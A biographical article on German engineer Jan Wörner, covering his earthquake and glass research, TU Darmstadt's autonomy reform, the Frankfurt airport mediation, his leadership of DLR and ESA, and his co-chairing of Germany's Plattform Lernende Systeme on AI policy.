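# Jan Wörner: from civil engineering to ESA, acatech and German AI policy

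## Engineer and university president, 1973–2007

Johann-Dietrich "Jan" Wörner, born in Kassel on 18 July 1954, is a German civil engineer who has spent most of his career running scientific institutions. He was president of the Technical University of Darmstadt (TU Darmstadt) from 24 July 1995 to 28 February 2007. From 1 March 2007 to 30 June 2015 he chaired the executive board of the German Aerospace Center (DLR), the national research organisation for aviation and space. He then served until 28 February 2021 as Director General of the European Space Agency (ESA), an intergovernmental body funded by its member states and separate from the European Union. From March 2021 to 30 June 2025 he was one of two presidents of acatech, Germany's national academy of science and engineering, which advises government and the public. He became involved in German AI policy through that role. Since 1 July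 2025 he has directed the Frankfurt Institute for Advanced Studies (FIAS), a foundation for theoretical research.

### Training and doctorate

Wörner began studying civil engineering at the Technical University of Berlin in 1973, moved to Darmstadt in 1975 and received his diploma there in 1979. He then worked for König und Heunisch, a firm of consulting engineers in Frankfurt, until 1990, so he did his research in Japan and his doctorate while he was a practising engineer. These dates follow the CV on FIAS's *Director* page, the most detailed one available, though it wrongly ends his DLR term in 2014. DLR's *About Jan Wörner* gives 30 June 2015.

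The shorter biographies differ on how long Wörner spent in Japan, where he studied earthquake safety. DLR gives two years from 1982. *Jan Woerner*, a profile by the International Astronautical Federation (IAF), and Tel Aviv University's *Dr. Johann-Dietrich Woerner* give one year, but they share so much wording that they hardly count as independent sources. FIAS dates the stay to 1982–1983, which fits about a year spanning a New Year, and the two-year figure probably comes from counting calendar years. The IAF and Tel Aviv profiles also say he graduated in 1985, but that was when he received his doctorate, six years after his diploma.

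The thesis dealt with component–structure interaction during earthquakes, according to Goethe University Frankfurt's *Jan Wörner new FIAS Director* (2025). A component here is a piece of equipment inside a building, such as a pump, a tank, a run of pipe or a control cabinet. The ground shakes the building, the building shakes the component, and the component pushes back on the building. Engineers often leave out this last effect. They compute how the building would move without the component, then apply the motion of the relevant floor to the component in a separate calculation. This causes little error for a light component whose natural frequency (the rate at which it swings when struck and left alone) is far from the building's, but it gives wrong results when the two frequencies coincide.

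A simple case shows by how much. It is an illustration, not a calculation of Wörner's. Take a building with natural frequency ω₀ and attach to it, on a flexible mount, a component with the same natural frequency and 1% of the building's mass. Call the mass ratio μ, here 0.01. If one treats the pair as a single system of two masses and two springs, free vibration at a frequency ω is possible only where (1 − x)² = μx, with x standing for (ω/ω₀)². Solving for x gives

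(ω/ω₀)² = 1 + μ/2 ± √(μ + μ²/4)

With μ = 0.01, the right-hand side is about 0.905 or 1.105, and the square roots are 0.951 and 1.051. The single shared frequency therefore splits into two, about 5% below and 5% above the original. A building that swayed at 5 Hz now has natural frequencies near 4.76 and 5.26 Hz, and none at 5 Hz. The split grows with the square root of the mass ratio, so even small components matter, and a 1% mass has much more than a 1% effect.

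The two-step calculation misses this. It keeps both the building and the component at 5 Hz, so the floor drives the component at resonance. As a result, it usually predicts far more violent shaking than the component would really experience. In the coupled system, energy passes back and forth between the building and the component, about once every ten swings in this example. The sketch leaves out damping, which blurs the two peaks and reduces the error.

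The interaction between components and the structure matters more in a nuclear plant than in an office block, because the pumps and pipes have to keep cooling the reactor after an earthquake and some of the equipment is heavy. An engineer who overestimates the shaking may add supports that stop hot pipes from expanding, and one who gets the frequencies wrong may check a component against the wrong part of the earthquake's spectrum. *Nonlinear Effects in Component-Structure-Interaction* appeared in 1985 in a Brussels nuclear industry conference's proceedings on the seismic response of nuclear power plant systems. The Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, which elected Wörner in 2002, describes his consulting work on earthquake-resistant nuclear plants as the central basis of his later research.

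### Glass, concrete and structural safety

In 1990 Darmstadt appointed him professor of solid construction, the German term for building in concrete and masonry, and head of its testing and research institute. He was dean of civil engineering from 1992 to 1994. In 1993 he also became technical director of an institute for structural glass in Gelsenkirchen, and in 1994 he founded an engineering office, Wörner und Partner. He became professor of structural engineering in 1995.

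Leopoldina names two strands in his research. One was safety under unusual loads from earthquakes, explosions, and liquids that would pollute groundwater if they leaked through a structure. The other was materials that builders did not yet trust to carry load. Fibre concrete contains short fibres that bridge cracks as they open, which makes a brittle material tougher. Textile concrete replaces steel bars with a mesh of technical fibres. The mesh does not rust, so it needs less concrete around it and the part can be thin. TU Darmstadt's *Prof. Dr.-Ing. Johann-Dietrich Wörner* also lists the reliability of recycled concrete and reinforcing bars made of glass-fibre plastic.

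Half of that list concerns glass. Unlike steel, glass does not yield before it breaks, so it gives no warning, and it often breaks from a tiny flaw at an edge or a drilled hole. This makes the point fittings that hold a glass façade a research problem in themselves. The bibliography in Structurae's *Johann‐Dietrich Wörner* includes a 1993 paper with Xiaofeng Shen and Bernhard Sagmeister on load sharing in insulating glass units. When wind presses on the outer pane of a double window, the sealed gas behind it passes part of the load to the inner pane, and a designer has to know how much. The problem resembles the one in his thesis because neither pane can be calculated alone. Structurae also lists a 2004 paper with K. Boxheimer, published while Wörner was president, on how glass panels weaken under repeated loading.

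### Autonomy for TU Darmstadt

Wörner stood for president in 1995 on the slogan *Autonomie durch Profil*, autonomy through a distinct profile. German universities answered to the ministry of their federal state. In Hesse, a single law had imposed the same rules on all of them since 1988, and the state even had a say in the president's official car, Wörner (2006) told an audience in *Universität als Unternehmen*. By his account, it took eight years to persuade the politicians. Roland Koch, Hesse's premier, announced step-by-step autonomy in April 2003, with Darmstadt as the model. TU Darmstadt's *Zielvereinbarung* (2002), a draft agreement with the state, had already traced the phrase "model university" to a government statement of March 1999.

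The result was Land Hessen's *Gesetz zur organisatorischen Fortentwicklung der Technischen Universität Darmstadt* (the TUD law), dated 5 December 2004 and in force from 1 January 2005. Wörner said that every party in the state parliament voted for it. The university, which had helped to draft the law, scheduled the vote on its new internal constitution for the afternoon of 16 June 2004, the day parliament was due to pass the bill. Parliament did not take up the bill that day, so the university had its constitution before it had the legal basis for one.

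The state transferred powers over appointments, money and building to the university. It took over the whole procedure for choosing professors. In principle the president could have chosen them personally, though Wörner remarked that anyone who tried would soon lose the office. The state paid a single global budget and asked for reports in return, and the university could use state funds to set up companies. The university replaced the state building office as the client for its construction projects. The version of the law now in force gives it €22.5 million a year for construction and equipment and lets it sell state land that it uses, with the proceeds going into its investment funds. The law also made the university an employer in its own right, but existing staff transferred from the state only on 1 January 2010, after Wörner had left.

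The state still checks that the university acts lawfully and backs its debts, and the science minister remains the president's superior. A council of ten outsiders, five named by the university and five by the state, sits between the two. Wörner wanted the state to keep some role, arguing that it should set goals and leave the means to the university. He also believed that anyone making decisions must have a mandate and be removable. When the law took effect, he resigned, saying that the university had elected him to head a subordinate agency, then stood again and won. He gave departments control of their full budgets, including staff costs, but kept the final decision on each professorship.

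*2022 Prof Johann Dietrich-Wörner*, an award citation from the Council of European Aerospace Societies (CEAS), credits Wörner with creating Germany's first autonomous university. Saß (2016), in *Wenn wir gemeinsam die Verantwortung tragen*, reached a more cautious conclusion after reanalysing eight interviews from December 2010 with the university's chancellor and heads of administration. He found that the change was incremental rather than radical. Darmstadt had taken further an approach to public management that the whole state was already adopting. The idea of local responsibility was firmly established in the central administration, but he saw clear gaps in its application at lower levels. His finding about the gaps is more credible because he worked at the university himself and the interviewees were the people who had gained most from the reform.

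Early on, the student committee welcomed autonomy in principle but wanted more democratic elements in the new structure, according to its minutes, *Protokoll der AStA-Sitzung* (AStA TU Darmstadt, 2004). Constitutional doubts about the model are a main part of Smeddinck's legal analysis, *Das TU-Darmstadt-Gesetz* (2008), which also compares the model with the reforms that other states had passed since 2004.

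In *Die Autonomie hat sich voll bewährt* (2014), a statement on its annual report to parliament, TU Darmstadt judged that it had used its freedom well but also reported problems. The original model made new professors employees instead of civil servants, which cost the university considerably more. Wörner had defended this as more honest accounting, because later generations have to pay civil servants' pensions. The building budget was also too small. The legislature has since changed the law to allow either status, and the state refunds the extra cost of contracts made before the end of 2015. The university kept its powers over building and appointments. The current version of the law runs until 31 December 2026.

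Autonomy did not bring money either. In 2006 Wörner put Darmstadt's funding at about €9,600 per student, against €15,000 at TU Munich and €52,000 at ETH Zurich. That year the university also lost its chance at "elite" status in the national excellence competition because none of its graduate-school proposals passed review. Wörner said that anyone who wants competition has to be willing to appear in the newspapers as a loser.

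### The Frankfurt airport dialogue

From 2000 Wörner also chaired the Regional Dialogue Forum on the expansion of Frankfurt airport. Building the previous runway, Startbahn West, had ended in violence, and when Lufthansa's chief executive called for more capacity in 1997, the Hessian government tried mediation first. Hessischer Landtag's *Anhörung zum Frankfurter Flughafen* (2000) names the mediators as Klaus Hänsch, Frank Niethammer and Kurt Oeser. They recommended a package: a new runway, better use of the existing ones, a ban on night flights from 11 pm to 5 am, an "anti-noise pact", and a forum, the one Wörner chaired, to continue the talks.

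The fullest account of the forum is in *Formelle und informelle Instrumente* by Külzer (2009), who worked for the airport's operator, Fraport. The forum had 26 members, including Fraport, Lufthansa, air traffic control, the pilots' association, chambers of commerce, towns such as Darmstadt, Mainz and Kelsterbach, a trade union, citizens' initiatives and the churches. It cost about €15 million, which the state and Fraport split. Mediation normally comes before an official planning procedure, but this forum ran alongside one, in which the authorities received about 127,000 objections. Wörner justified doing the job by arguing that the public distrusts universities less than most institutions, and that a university owes it to society to use that trust.

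The mediation had already endorsed the runway, so most of the argument was about noise and night flights. Lufthansa wanted a "practicable" night-flight ban with room for scheduled flights. Air traffic control rejected many of the proposed flight paths as impractical or unsafe. In spring 2003 many towns stayed away because they feared that anything they said in the forum might weaken them in court, and they returned only after a legal opinion reassured them. The two big environmental associations, BUND and NABU, suspended their membership from the start, and BUND called the forum a fig leaf.

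*Dialogue forum in Frankfurt* (Charalambis, 2022), written for the body that runs the successor forum's office, lists among the forum's results a regional noise index, the anti-noise pact, and the inclusion of the night-flight ban in Fraport's planning application. But the members never jointly adopted the pact. On 14 September 2007 a large majority "took note" of a paper in Wörner's name, which he forwarded to the planning authority, and that December the aviation companies made their own voluntary commitments. The approval of 18 December 2007 allowed an average of 17 scheduled flights a night during the hours that were meant to be quiet, because the authority thought a total ban would not survive in court. Towns, associations, airlines and residents all sued. According to the timeline in *Frankfurt Airport* (2022), a night curfew did apply when the runway opened in October 2011, more than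 three years after the forum's last session on 13 June 2008.

Some towns told the press that the forum had served to weaken their resistance while the real decisions were made elsewhere. Offenbach dismissed it as an alibi, yet wanted a seat in its successor. In April 2008 the citizens' initiative WIDEMA accused Wörner of shutting it and noise-affected towns out of talks. In the speech *Das Stuttgart 21-Prinzip*, von Herrmann (2013), an opponent of Stuttgart's new railway station, spoke of a sham mediation and thanked the Frankfurt protesters for warning Stuttgart about Wörner. Külzer answers that the opponents expected something the forum could never deliver, because expansion was part of its founding package. She is right about the mandate, but that is close to what the critics were complaining about. The forum did pay for expert reports that none of the towns could have afforded, and several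 towns cited them in their objections to the runway.

Goethe University Frankfurt's notice describes Wörner as airport mediator "since 2020", almost certainly a slip for 2000. In 2006 he described himself as five years into the job. *Ergebnisse des Monitoring des 1. Maßnahmenpakets Aktiver Schallschutz am Flughafen Frankfurt/Main* (Gebauer, Ockel and Barth, 2012) lists him on the successor forum's board. In October 2012 he presented three noise-reduction measures to the press on the forum's behalf, according to his slides, *Einführung drei Maßnahmen Aktiver Schallschutz* (Wörner, 2012).

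### Honours to 2007

Six universities gave Wörner honorary doctorates in these years: the State University of New York (1998), the Technical University of Moldova (1999), the Politehnica University of Bucharest and the Saint Petersburg State University of Economics (both 2000), the École centrale de Lyon (2003) and the Mongolian Technical University (2005). In 2007, the year he left Darmstadt for DLR, he received the Fraunhofer Medal and the Johann-Heinrich-Merck-Ehrung.

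## Head of DLR and ESA, 2007–2021

### The German Aerospace Center

DLR's senate elected Wörner chairman in November 2006, and he took over on 1 March 2007. He had belonged to the senate since 2002 (DLR, 2006), and his predecessor, Sigmar Wittig, had long sat on the university council of Wörner's university, TU Darmstadt. On his first day, Wörner said he wanted to give the centre new impetus "as an engineer" and represent Germany's space agency abroad (DLR, 2007).

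DLR's institutes research aviation, space, energy, transport and security. DLR is also the national space agency, which plans and carries out Germany's space programme for the federal government. As a *Projektträger*, an administrator of funding programmes, it manages research projects. The executive board answers to a senate of 33 people from science, industry and government.

In DLR's interview *Für mich beginnt die Zukunft heute* (2010), Wörner admitted that he had not known exactly what he was taking on and had wondered whether a civil engineer could win the trust of DLR's specialists. He and the staff had since worked out a strategy for the whole centre, called *Ein DLR* (One DLR), with common quality standards, a single personnel policy and easier movement between its parts. He wanted politicians to set binding goals and "guardrails" instead of detailed rules and case-by-case instructions.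 He had asked the state of Hesse for much the same thing when he ran TU Darmstadt.

The CEAS award citation credits him with turning a "loose association of institutes" into a jointly operating research centre, but it does not show how closely the institutes worked together before or after. DLR already had one board and one senate when he arrived. Nearly four years later, Wörner still described positioning DLR as a whole as work in progress.

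DLR's staff grew from 5,000 to over 8,000 during Wörner's eight years as chairman, according to *Johann-Dietrich Wörner becomes new Director General of ESA* (2015), published the day before he changed jobs. The article does not explain this increase of about 60%. A publicly funded centre grows when governments and clients give it more money or new tasks. Its chairman can argue for those decisions but makes few of them alone, so the headcount shows that DLR flourished under Wörner but not how much he contributed.

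In June 2011 the senate appointed him for another five years, but he left for ESA before that second term ended. The chairmanship had prepared him to ask governments for money at ESA, because he had already seen how they decide what to pay. According to IAF, he led the German delegation to ESA from 2007 to 2015 and chaired the ESA Council, where the member states meet, from 2012 to 2014.

### Stuttgart 21

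In February 2011 the state government of Baden-Württemberg appointed Wörner as a mediator for Stuttgart 21, a project to replace the city's terminus with an underground station and about 30 kilometres of tunnels. Thousands had protested against it. Heiner Geißler, a former general secretary of the Christian Democrats, had already led nine rounds of talks between supporters and opponents. DW's *Stuttgart railway project* (2010) reported that he supported the project but demanded concessions. Geißler also recommended a forum to accompany the project. Wörner, who had chaired the Frankfurt airport forum, was to start it.

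He seems to have got no further than preparing the forum. DLR (2011) listed him in June 2011 as having "prepared" it, and he later complained that nobody had set it up even months after the arbitration. It is unclear when or how his mandate formally ended. In a state referendum that November, 58.9% voted No, which meant that construction would continue.

In *Akzeptanz und Machbarkeit*, a talk to the German commission on storing highly radioactive waste, Wörner (2015) contrasted Stuttgart with Frankfurt. Mediation in Frankfurt came before the formal planning procedure and shaped the application, whereas the authorities in Stuttgart turned to public participation only after they had approved the central plans and the protests had grown. He added that people often made speeches for the audience because the Stuttgart talks took place entirely in public.

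He also thought arbitration was the wrong tool. It aims for a compromise, which may suit a wage dispute, whereas mediation starts with what each side wants. He illustrated this with two people quarrelling over an orange. Cutting it in half gives each of them 50%, but if they talk first, they may find that one wants to eat the flesh and the other wants the oil in the peel, so both can have everything they want. Those two wishes are compatible. It is harder to reconcile residents who want to sleep at 2 am with an airline that wants to land then, a dispute Wörner had spent years working on in Frankfurt.

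The talk also explains how he thinks about risk. Engineers multiply the probability of a failure by the damage it would cause:

R = p × D

He explained that in construction, the permitted probability of failure falls by a factor of ten from one class of consequences to the next. Within a class, it stays the same however large the damage, so the accepted risk rises with the damage. For example, if one structure could kill a hundred times as many people as another with the same permitted probability, its accepted risk is a hundred times as high.

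The public judges risk differently. People tolerate more danger when they feel in control, as they do when driving, or when they expect a benefit. They also react more strongly to one large accident than to many small ones. Wörner compared the 101 deaths in the Eschede train crash with deaths on German roads, which he put at one every two hours. At that rate, as many people die on the roads in about eight and a half days. He proposed adding factors to the formula to account for expected benefit, perceived control, the importance of the damage and the psychological effect of its size.

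He conceded that even the corrected formula would not make people accept accidents like Chernobyl or Fukushima. However unlikely such accidents are, he wanted to limit the largest possible damage to a level that society accepts, even if this restricts how big a structure can be.

### Raising money for ESA

Wörner became ESA's Director General on 1 July 2015, the first German in the post since Reimar Lüst left in 1990. ESA had 22 member states during his term, and each had to contribute to the mandatory programmes, mainly science and basic activities, according to the size of its economy. Most other programmes are optional, so each government decides whether to join and how much to pay. Ministers make these decisions at a meeting about every three years. The Director General designs the package of programmes and argues for it, but cannot make governments fund the optional ones.

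"NASA has one government. We have 22," Wörner said, as quoted in The Space Review's *Funding Europe's space ambitions*. But ESA can count on its money for three years or more, an advantage over NASA, which has to secure its budget every year.

His first ministerial meeting as Director General was in Lucerne in December 2016. He presented it under the slogan "Space 4.0", which ESA's *Media backgrounder* (2016) described as an era in which companies, universities and citizens join the few governments that were once the only ones active in space. ESA asked for about €11 billion, and ministers allocated €10.3 billion (ESA, 2016). The amounts cover periods of different lengths, some running to 2025.

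| Programme family | Proposed, € million | Agreed, € million |
|---|---|---|
| Science, research and development (mandatory) | 3,900 | 3,813 |
| Launchers | 1,700 | 1,611 |
| Exploration | 1,600 | 1,452 |
| Earth observation | 1,600 | 1,370 |
| Telecommunications | 1,200 | 1,280 |
| Technology | 300 | 445 |
| Prodex (scientific experiments) | 200 | 172 |
| Navigation | 100 | 69 |
| Space safety | 400 | 95 |

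The mandatory programmes received nearly everything ESA had proposed. Governments could choose how much to give the other programmes, and they gave technology about 50% more than ESA had proposed and space safety less than a quarter of the proposed amount. ESA lost its Asteroid Impact Mission, a probe that would have observed NASA crashing a spacecraft into the small moon of the asteroid Didymos. The agreed sums also include extra money for programmes already under way, so ESA's proposals received somewhat less than the totals suggest.

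Wörner began preparing for the next meeting, in Seville in November 2019, about two years ahead. He asked the governments directly whether he should drop any proposal and let them reply in confidence, but none named one. In ESA's *Record funding for European space investments in Seville*, he said he had also explained the benefits to citizens, scientists, company leaders and politicians.

ESA (2019) announced its biggest budget ever but did not state the total in the text. Wörner gave it as €14.4 billion, "even more than I proposed", in remarks reported by NDTV. The European Space Sciences Committee's *European Space Science Committee endorses €14.4 billion Space19+ programmes for Europe* (2019) gives the same figure. Rocchi's *Space19+ Conference* gives the exact approved sum as €14.388 billion, just under 1% more than the €14.256 billion proposed. The €14.5 billion in the CEAS citation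 is therefore slightly too high. The Space Review's figure of €12.45 billion covers only the first three years, for which ESA had asked for €12.5 billion, while the total also includes money for science and basic activities in years four and five.

Seville was a clear success for him, and no programme had to stop, whereas one had in 2016. The science programme got its first significant increase in 25 years, and Earth observation received about 6% more than ESA had requested. Ministers also funded Hera, a new mission to Didymos, but space safety again fell short, receiving a little under three-quarters of the €600 million requested. "We intended to get more, but this is life," Wörner said. ESA cut back a planned solar observatory, limiting work to its instruments.

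It is hard to tell how much of this was due to his persuasion and how much to what governments already wanted. He also led the less successful campaign in 2016. He prepared longer for the second one, but he also named climate change as a strong driver, which is consistent with the extra money for Earth observation.

The ministers made space safety one of ESA's basic areas of work. It covered asteroid defence, the removal of debris from orbit and "plans for automation of space traffic control", which were the closest item to AI in the 2019 announcement.

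### The Moon Village

Shortly before he joined ESA, Wörner suggested a research station on the Moon to follow the International Space Station. He called the idea the Moon Village. According to *Come One, Come All* in Scientific American, countries, companies, universities and individuals could send people, robots or experiments. In *Moon Village*, which ESA published with its material for the 2016 ministerial meeting, Wörner mentions mining, tourism and a radio telescope on the far side, where the Moon would block interference from Earth. Crews could also test methods on the Moon, such as 3D printing with local material, for flights farther into the solar system.

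In that text he explained that the "village" in Moon Village meant a community that forms when groups pool their interests and abilities without first sorting out every detail. He insisted that the Moon Village was "neither a project nor a programme". It had no fixed plan or timetable.

He had been more concrete in February 2016, when he told Euronews (2016), "My intention is to build up a permanent base station on the Moon." Even then he meant a station open to different states. By July 2019 he was describing to Euronews (2019) a concept for "combining different actors worldwide". An open concept is much harder to fail at than a base, because people can see whether an agency has built a base. But it also gives a finance minister nothing to pay for, since an agency can't cost or schedule it as it could a base.

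A reader asked on ESA's blog when the first concrete missions would come. ESA's communication department replied that this was difficult to say, "as it is still a concept and a vision", though many public and private bodies had shown interest. Wörner said the openness was intentional, because it would let many nations take part and leave their differences on Earth. He told ROOM (2016) that he would be just as happy with another solution that had the same advantages.

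This is a reasonable way to start a conversation among agencies, but it does not explain how anything would get built. The ISS, which he cited as the model of cooperation, depended on specific commitments. Europe, for example, met part of its obligations by supplying a service module for NASA's Orion spacecraft.

When Wörner (2016) posted a talk on the Moon Village, another reader raised an objection about cost that a more detailed plan would not have answered. The reader argued that flights to low Earth orbit should first become at least ten times cheaper, or governments would eventually cancel the lunar programme as they had cancelled Apollo.

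In 2019, ministers funded a refuelling and communications module, a living module to be developed with Japan, and work on a cargo lander. These gave ESA a larger part in Artemis, NASA's programme to return people to the Moon. Artemis combines several countries and private companies, but it is more conventional than Wörner's proposal because NASA leads it and its partners commit to particular pieces of equipment. CEAS writes that it has brought his vision within reach, but Artemis is better evidence that he was right about the demand for lunar cooperation than that his open format could deliver it.

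### The Schiaparelli landing

On 19 October 2016 ESA tried to land a test module called Schiaparelli on Mars. The module was part of ExoMars, a joint programme with the Russian space agency Roscosmos, and was meant to prove the technology for a later rover. It had travelled with the Trace Gas Orbiter, which entered orbit around Mars the same day.

In the first half of the descent, the heat shield worked and the parachute opened at an altitude of 12 km and a speed of 1,730 km/h, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016). Then the module began to rotate faster than expected. The rotation sensor briefly reached the top of its range, and the software's estimate of which way the module was pointing became badly wrong.

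That error also spoiled the altitude. A radar measures the distance d to the ground along its beam, and in simplified form the computer finds the height from

h = d × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the beam and the vertical. If the computer wrongly believes that θ is more than 90°, the cosine is negative and so is the height. Schiaparelli's computer calculated that the module was below ground level.

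It therefore released the parachute early, fired the thrusters for 3 seconds instead of 30, and switched on the systems meant for use on the surface, while the module was still about 3.7 km up. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* (2017) puts the impact speed at 540 km/h. A simple calculation supports this figure, since an object dropped from rest at that height on Mars would hit the ground at about 600 km/h without air resistance.

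Wörner nevertheless called the mission an engineering success because of the data it had sent back. The inquiry, chaired by ESA's Inspector General, partly agreed, finding that the module had come very close to landing successfully and had achieved a very important part of its objectives. The orbiter had relayed the module's data live during the descent, which let engineers reconstruct the failure. Wörner said in 2017 that a lucky landing would probably have left other weaknesses undiscovered.

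Schiaparelli crashed partly because the engineers' model of the parachute's opening was unrealistic and their statistical simulations left out worst cases, according to Spaceflight101's *Weak Simulations, Inadequate Software & Mismanagement caused Schiaparelli Crash Landing*. They had not expected the sensor to exceed its range, so they had not firmly specified what the software should do if it did. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had already studied this kind of motion under a parachute for its own Mars landings. Leonard David, a space journalist, lists weak fault handling and poor management of subcontractors among the other root causes the inquiry identified. Better analysis on the ground could have exposed at least some of these problems without a crash.

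Schiaparelli also never demonstrated that it could brake with its thrusters and touch down, and its surface instruments returned only one packet of housekeeping data. ESA asked the inquiry board, among other things, to work out what the "lack of demonstration" meant for the next mission (ESA, *ExoMars 2016*, 2017). Wörner's claim holds for the entry, the parachute and the orbiter. Schiaparelli failed as a landing test, though the failure was instructive.

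He expected the lessons to benefit the rover due for launch in 2020. ESA and Roscosmos postponed that launch, and their cooperation on the rover ended after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

### Departure and later honours

Wörner left ESA on 28 February 2021, after five years and eight months, and moved to acatech. Josef Aschbacher, who had directed ESA's Earth observation programmes under him, succeeded him the next day.

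Germany awarded Wörner the Officer's Cross of its Order of Merit in 2016 for his work to support young scientists and promote Germany as a place for science and technology. He received the CEAS award in 2022. He is also a knight of the French Legion of Honour and an honorary fellow of the Royal Aeronautical Society.

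## acatech and the national AI platform, 2021–2026

### An academy with two presidents

acatech's Executive Board elected Wörner president on 19 March 2021, within three weeks of his leaving ESA, and he took office immediately (acatech, 2021). He succeeded Dieter Spath as one of the academy's two presidents.

acatech's advisory mission dates from 2008, when the federal government and the states began to fund it jointly, according to acatech's *How we communicate*. It works on government commissions and also starts projects of its own.

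The academy draws on two groups, its members and its Senate. The members are scientists elected for their research, mostly engineers and natural scientists but also economists, social scientists and humanities scholars. They work unpaid and numbered 682 by the end of 2024. The Senate had 109 leading figures from technology companies, industry associations and the big research organisations. The Executive Board directs the scientific work. Twelve of its 18 members come from the scientists and six from the Senate, according to acatech's annual report for 2024. The board also chooses the two presidents, one to represent the scientists and one from the Senate to represent industry. Wörner was the science president throughout.

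In 2024 Bavaria gave acatech €2.5 million in basic funding and the federal government gave it €1.25 million. That is about €17,000 for each of its 216 employees, so most of its work must depend on project money, which it raises from public and private sources. One project, MISSION KI, develops quality and testing standards for AI applications. It started with €32 million of federal money, according to a notice on the news service idw. That is more than eight times acatech's basic funding for 2024.

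Wörner worked with three industry presidents. Karl-Heinz Streibich was already in office when Wörner arrived. Reinhard Ploss, who had run the chipmaker Infineon, took over in March 2022 but resigned that December for family reasons (acatech, 2022). Wörner then led the academy alone until March 2023, when the board elected Thomas Weber, a former research and development chief at Daimler (acatech, *Thomas Weber elected President of the National Academy of Science and Engineering*, 2023).

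When he took office, Wörner quoted Antoine de Saint-Exupéry's view that the task with the future is "not to foresee it, but to enable it". He called for a supportive policy framework, an unbroken chain from research to market, and a society that shapes new technologies according to its own values. Fraunhofer AISEC's *acatech Executive Committee elects Claudia Eckert as President* quotes farewell praise from his colleague Weber, who credited him with strengthening acatech "enormously in terms of content and structure". There was at least one substantial structural change. In September 2024 acatech began moving its transfer projects, which put research into practice, to a legally separate foundation to separate them more clearly from its scientific advice.

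### How AI came to Wörner

Wörner's research was on concrete, glass and earthquakes. He came to AI through Plattform Lernende Systeme ("learning systems platform"), a network of about 200 AI experts. The federal research minister and an acatech president have co-chaired its steering committee since 2017.

acatech has two presidents, and only one of them can hold the AI post. Spath held it first. He then handed it to Streibich, who took on the role of business expert under a division of duties, according to Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Change to joint leadership*. Ploss followed, and L3S, a research centre in Hanover, named him as co-chair alongside the minister, Bettina Stark-Watzinger. So for almost the first two years of Wörner's presidency, his colleagues from industry held the post.

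The co-chairmanship of Plattform Lernende Systeme passed to Wörner in January 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Ploss's resignation had left him as acatech's only president, and he kept the co-chairmanship when Weber arrived. In its notice on the next handover, Plattform Lernende Systeme (2025) wrote that he was giving up the role "at the end of his four-year term", but the four years refer to his acatech presidency. He co-chaired the platform for about two and a half years.

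### How the platform works

The research ministry founded the platform in 2017. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Zukunftsfähig mit KI* (2020) credits the suggestion to acatech and an expert forum on autonomous systems within the Hightech-Forum, which advised the government on innovation policy. acatech also supplies one of the platform's two chairs and runs the office that coordinates its work.

The members are volunteers from research institutes, companies, trade unions and other organisations, and they sit in seven working groups. Four groups cover questions common to all uses of AI: the underlying technology; work and training; business models; and security, privacy, law and ethics. The other three cover transport, health care and robots that learn. The law and ethics part of the security group meets about four times a year, according to *Christoph Bieber takes over as co-leader of the Law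 & Ethics Working Group*, a notice from the German internet research institute CAIS. The subgroup's members discuss current topics and turn the results into white papers, short overviews, interviews and videos.

*Mit KI zu Innovation und nachhaltigem Wachstum*, Plattform Lernende Systeme's progress report for the period when Wörner took over, describes some of the platform's work. Two groups jointly wrote a paper on the "criticality" of AI systems, meaning how much harm a system could do in a given use. They discussed how to decide when a system needs certification, which criteria to apply, and what infrastructure certification would require. The group on work, Fraunhofer IAO (an institute for industrial engineering) and the University of Augsburg asked companies what skills they needed. They found that companies had so far offered training mainly to their better-qualified employees.

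The platform also maintains an online map of AI applications in Germany. According to Bundesregierung (2019), a federal government report, two ministries launched the map for the government's 2018 digital summit and left its upkeep to the platform. By the time of the progress report, the map listed over 1,100 applications and development projects.

A third product is the monitoring, a set of twelve indicators that the platform compiles from its own research and other institutions' data. The 2022 edition included these figures:

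| Indicator | Figure | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Extra federal AI funding since 2019 | €2.9 billion | September 2022 |
| New AI professorships since 2019 | 100, of which 33 went to people from abroad | May 2022 |
| Employees with AI skills or AI-related work | 3.6% | 2021 |
| Scientific articles on AI | 6,732 | 2021 |
| New AI patent applications | 766 | 2019 |
| Private investment in AI | $1.98 billion | 2021 |
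| Publicly funded AI transfer centres | 103 | 2022 |

In May 2023 the German government told parliament that it had made €3.5 billion of extra money available for its AI strategy up to 2025. It had spent €1.28 billion of this and committed another €1.5 billion. In November 2023 the government was already counting 150 professorships.

The platform concluded from its indicators that German AI research was in good shape but that too little of it reached companies. Germany also filed few patents by international standards, and the number of new AI start-ups was falling. These conclusions follow from the data. The platform had less support for calling Germany a pioneer compared with the United States and China in areas including language technology. In the same report, Ute Schmid, a professor at Bamberg who co-led one of the platform's working groups, wrote that companies and institutes in those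 two countries had already achieved impressive results with large language models.

### From advice to policy

The platform's advice to government is easier to trace before Wörner's presidency than during it. Nineteen of its members took part in the six specialist forums where around 140 experts advised on Germany's first AI strategy, according to Plattform Lernende Systeme's *The German federal government's AI strategy*. The government's outline of that strategy (Bundesregierung, 2018) also drew on recommendations from the expert forum that had helped to propose the platform. Opposition members noted in a paper submitted to the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, that the governing parties had agreed to build a national AI research consortium out of the platform. The government adopted the strategy in November 2018 and revised it in December 2020 (Bundesregierung, *Fortschreibung der Strategie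 Künstliche Intelligenz*, 2020), while Wörner was still at ESA.

The main new document while he was co-chair was the AI action plan that Stark-Watzinger presented in August 2023. The Christian Democrats, then in opposition, asked how it had come about. The reply, the Bundesregierung's *Veröffentlichung, Umsetzung und Einordnung des Künstliche Intelligenz Aktionsplans* (2023), credited talks with "various" AI experts from science, business and society but did not name them. The party also asked for a list of the minister's meetings with the AI industry. The government answered that it had no duty to record all such talks and had not done so.

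Stark-Watzinger chaired the platform with Wörner, so she must have known its main positions. But her role also makes the platform's influence harder to measure, because where the two agree, she may have taken its advice or it may have adopted her priorities. The government's account does not link any particular measure in the plan to the platform, let alone to Wörner.

There is better evidence that the government was slow to use advice. In 2023 the left-wing party Die Linke complained that federal ministries and agencies were running more than 80 AI applications without following recommendations from the platform and two official commissions to sort AI systems into risk classes. The government referred the party to tables on individual applications and said that its test phase, which included work on risk models, was continuing. It cited voluntary guidelines for employment and welfare authorities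 as an example of progress. The complaint came from an opposition party, and the count of 80 dated from January 2022, a year before Wörner became co-chair. Still, the government could not point to a common risk model for its own AI after six years of advice from a platform that its own minister co-chaired.

### Industry, government and independence

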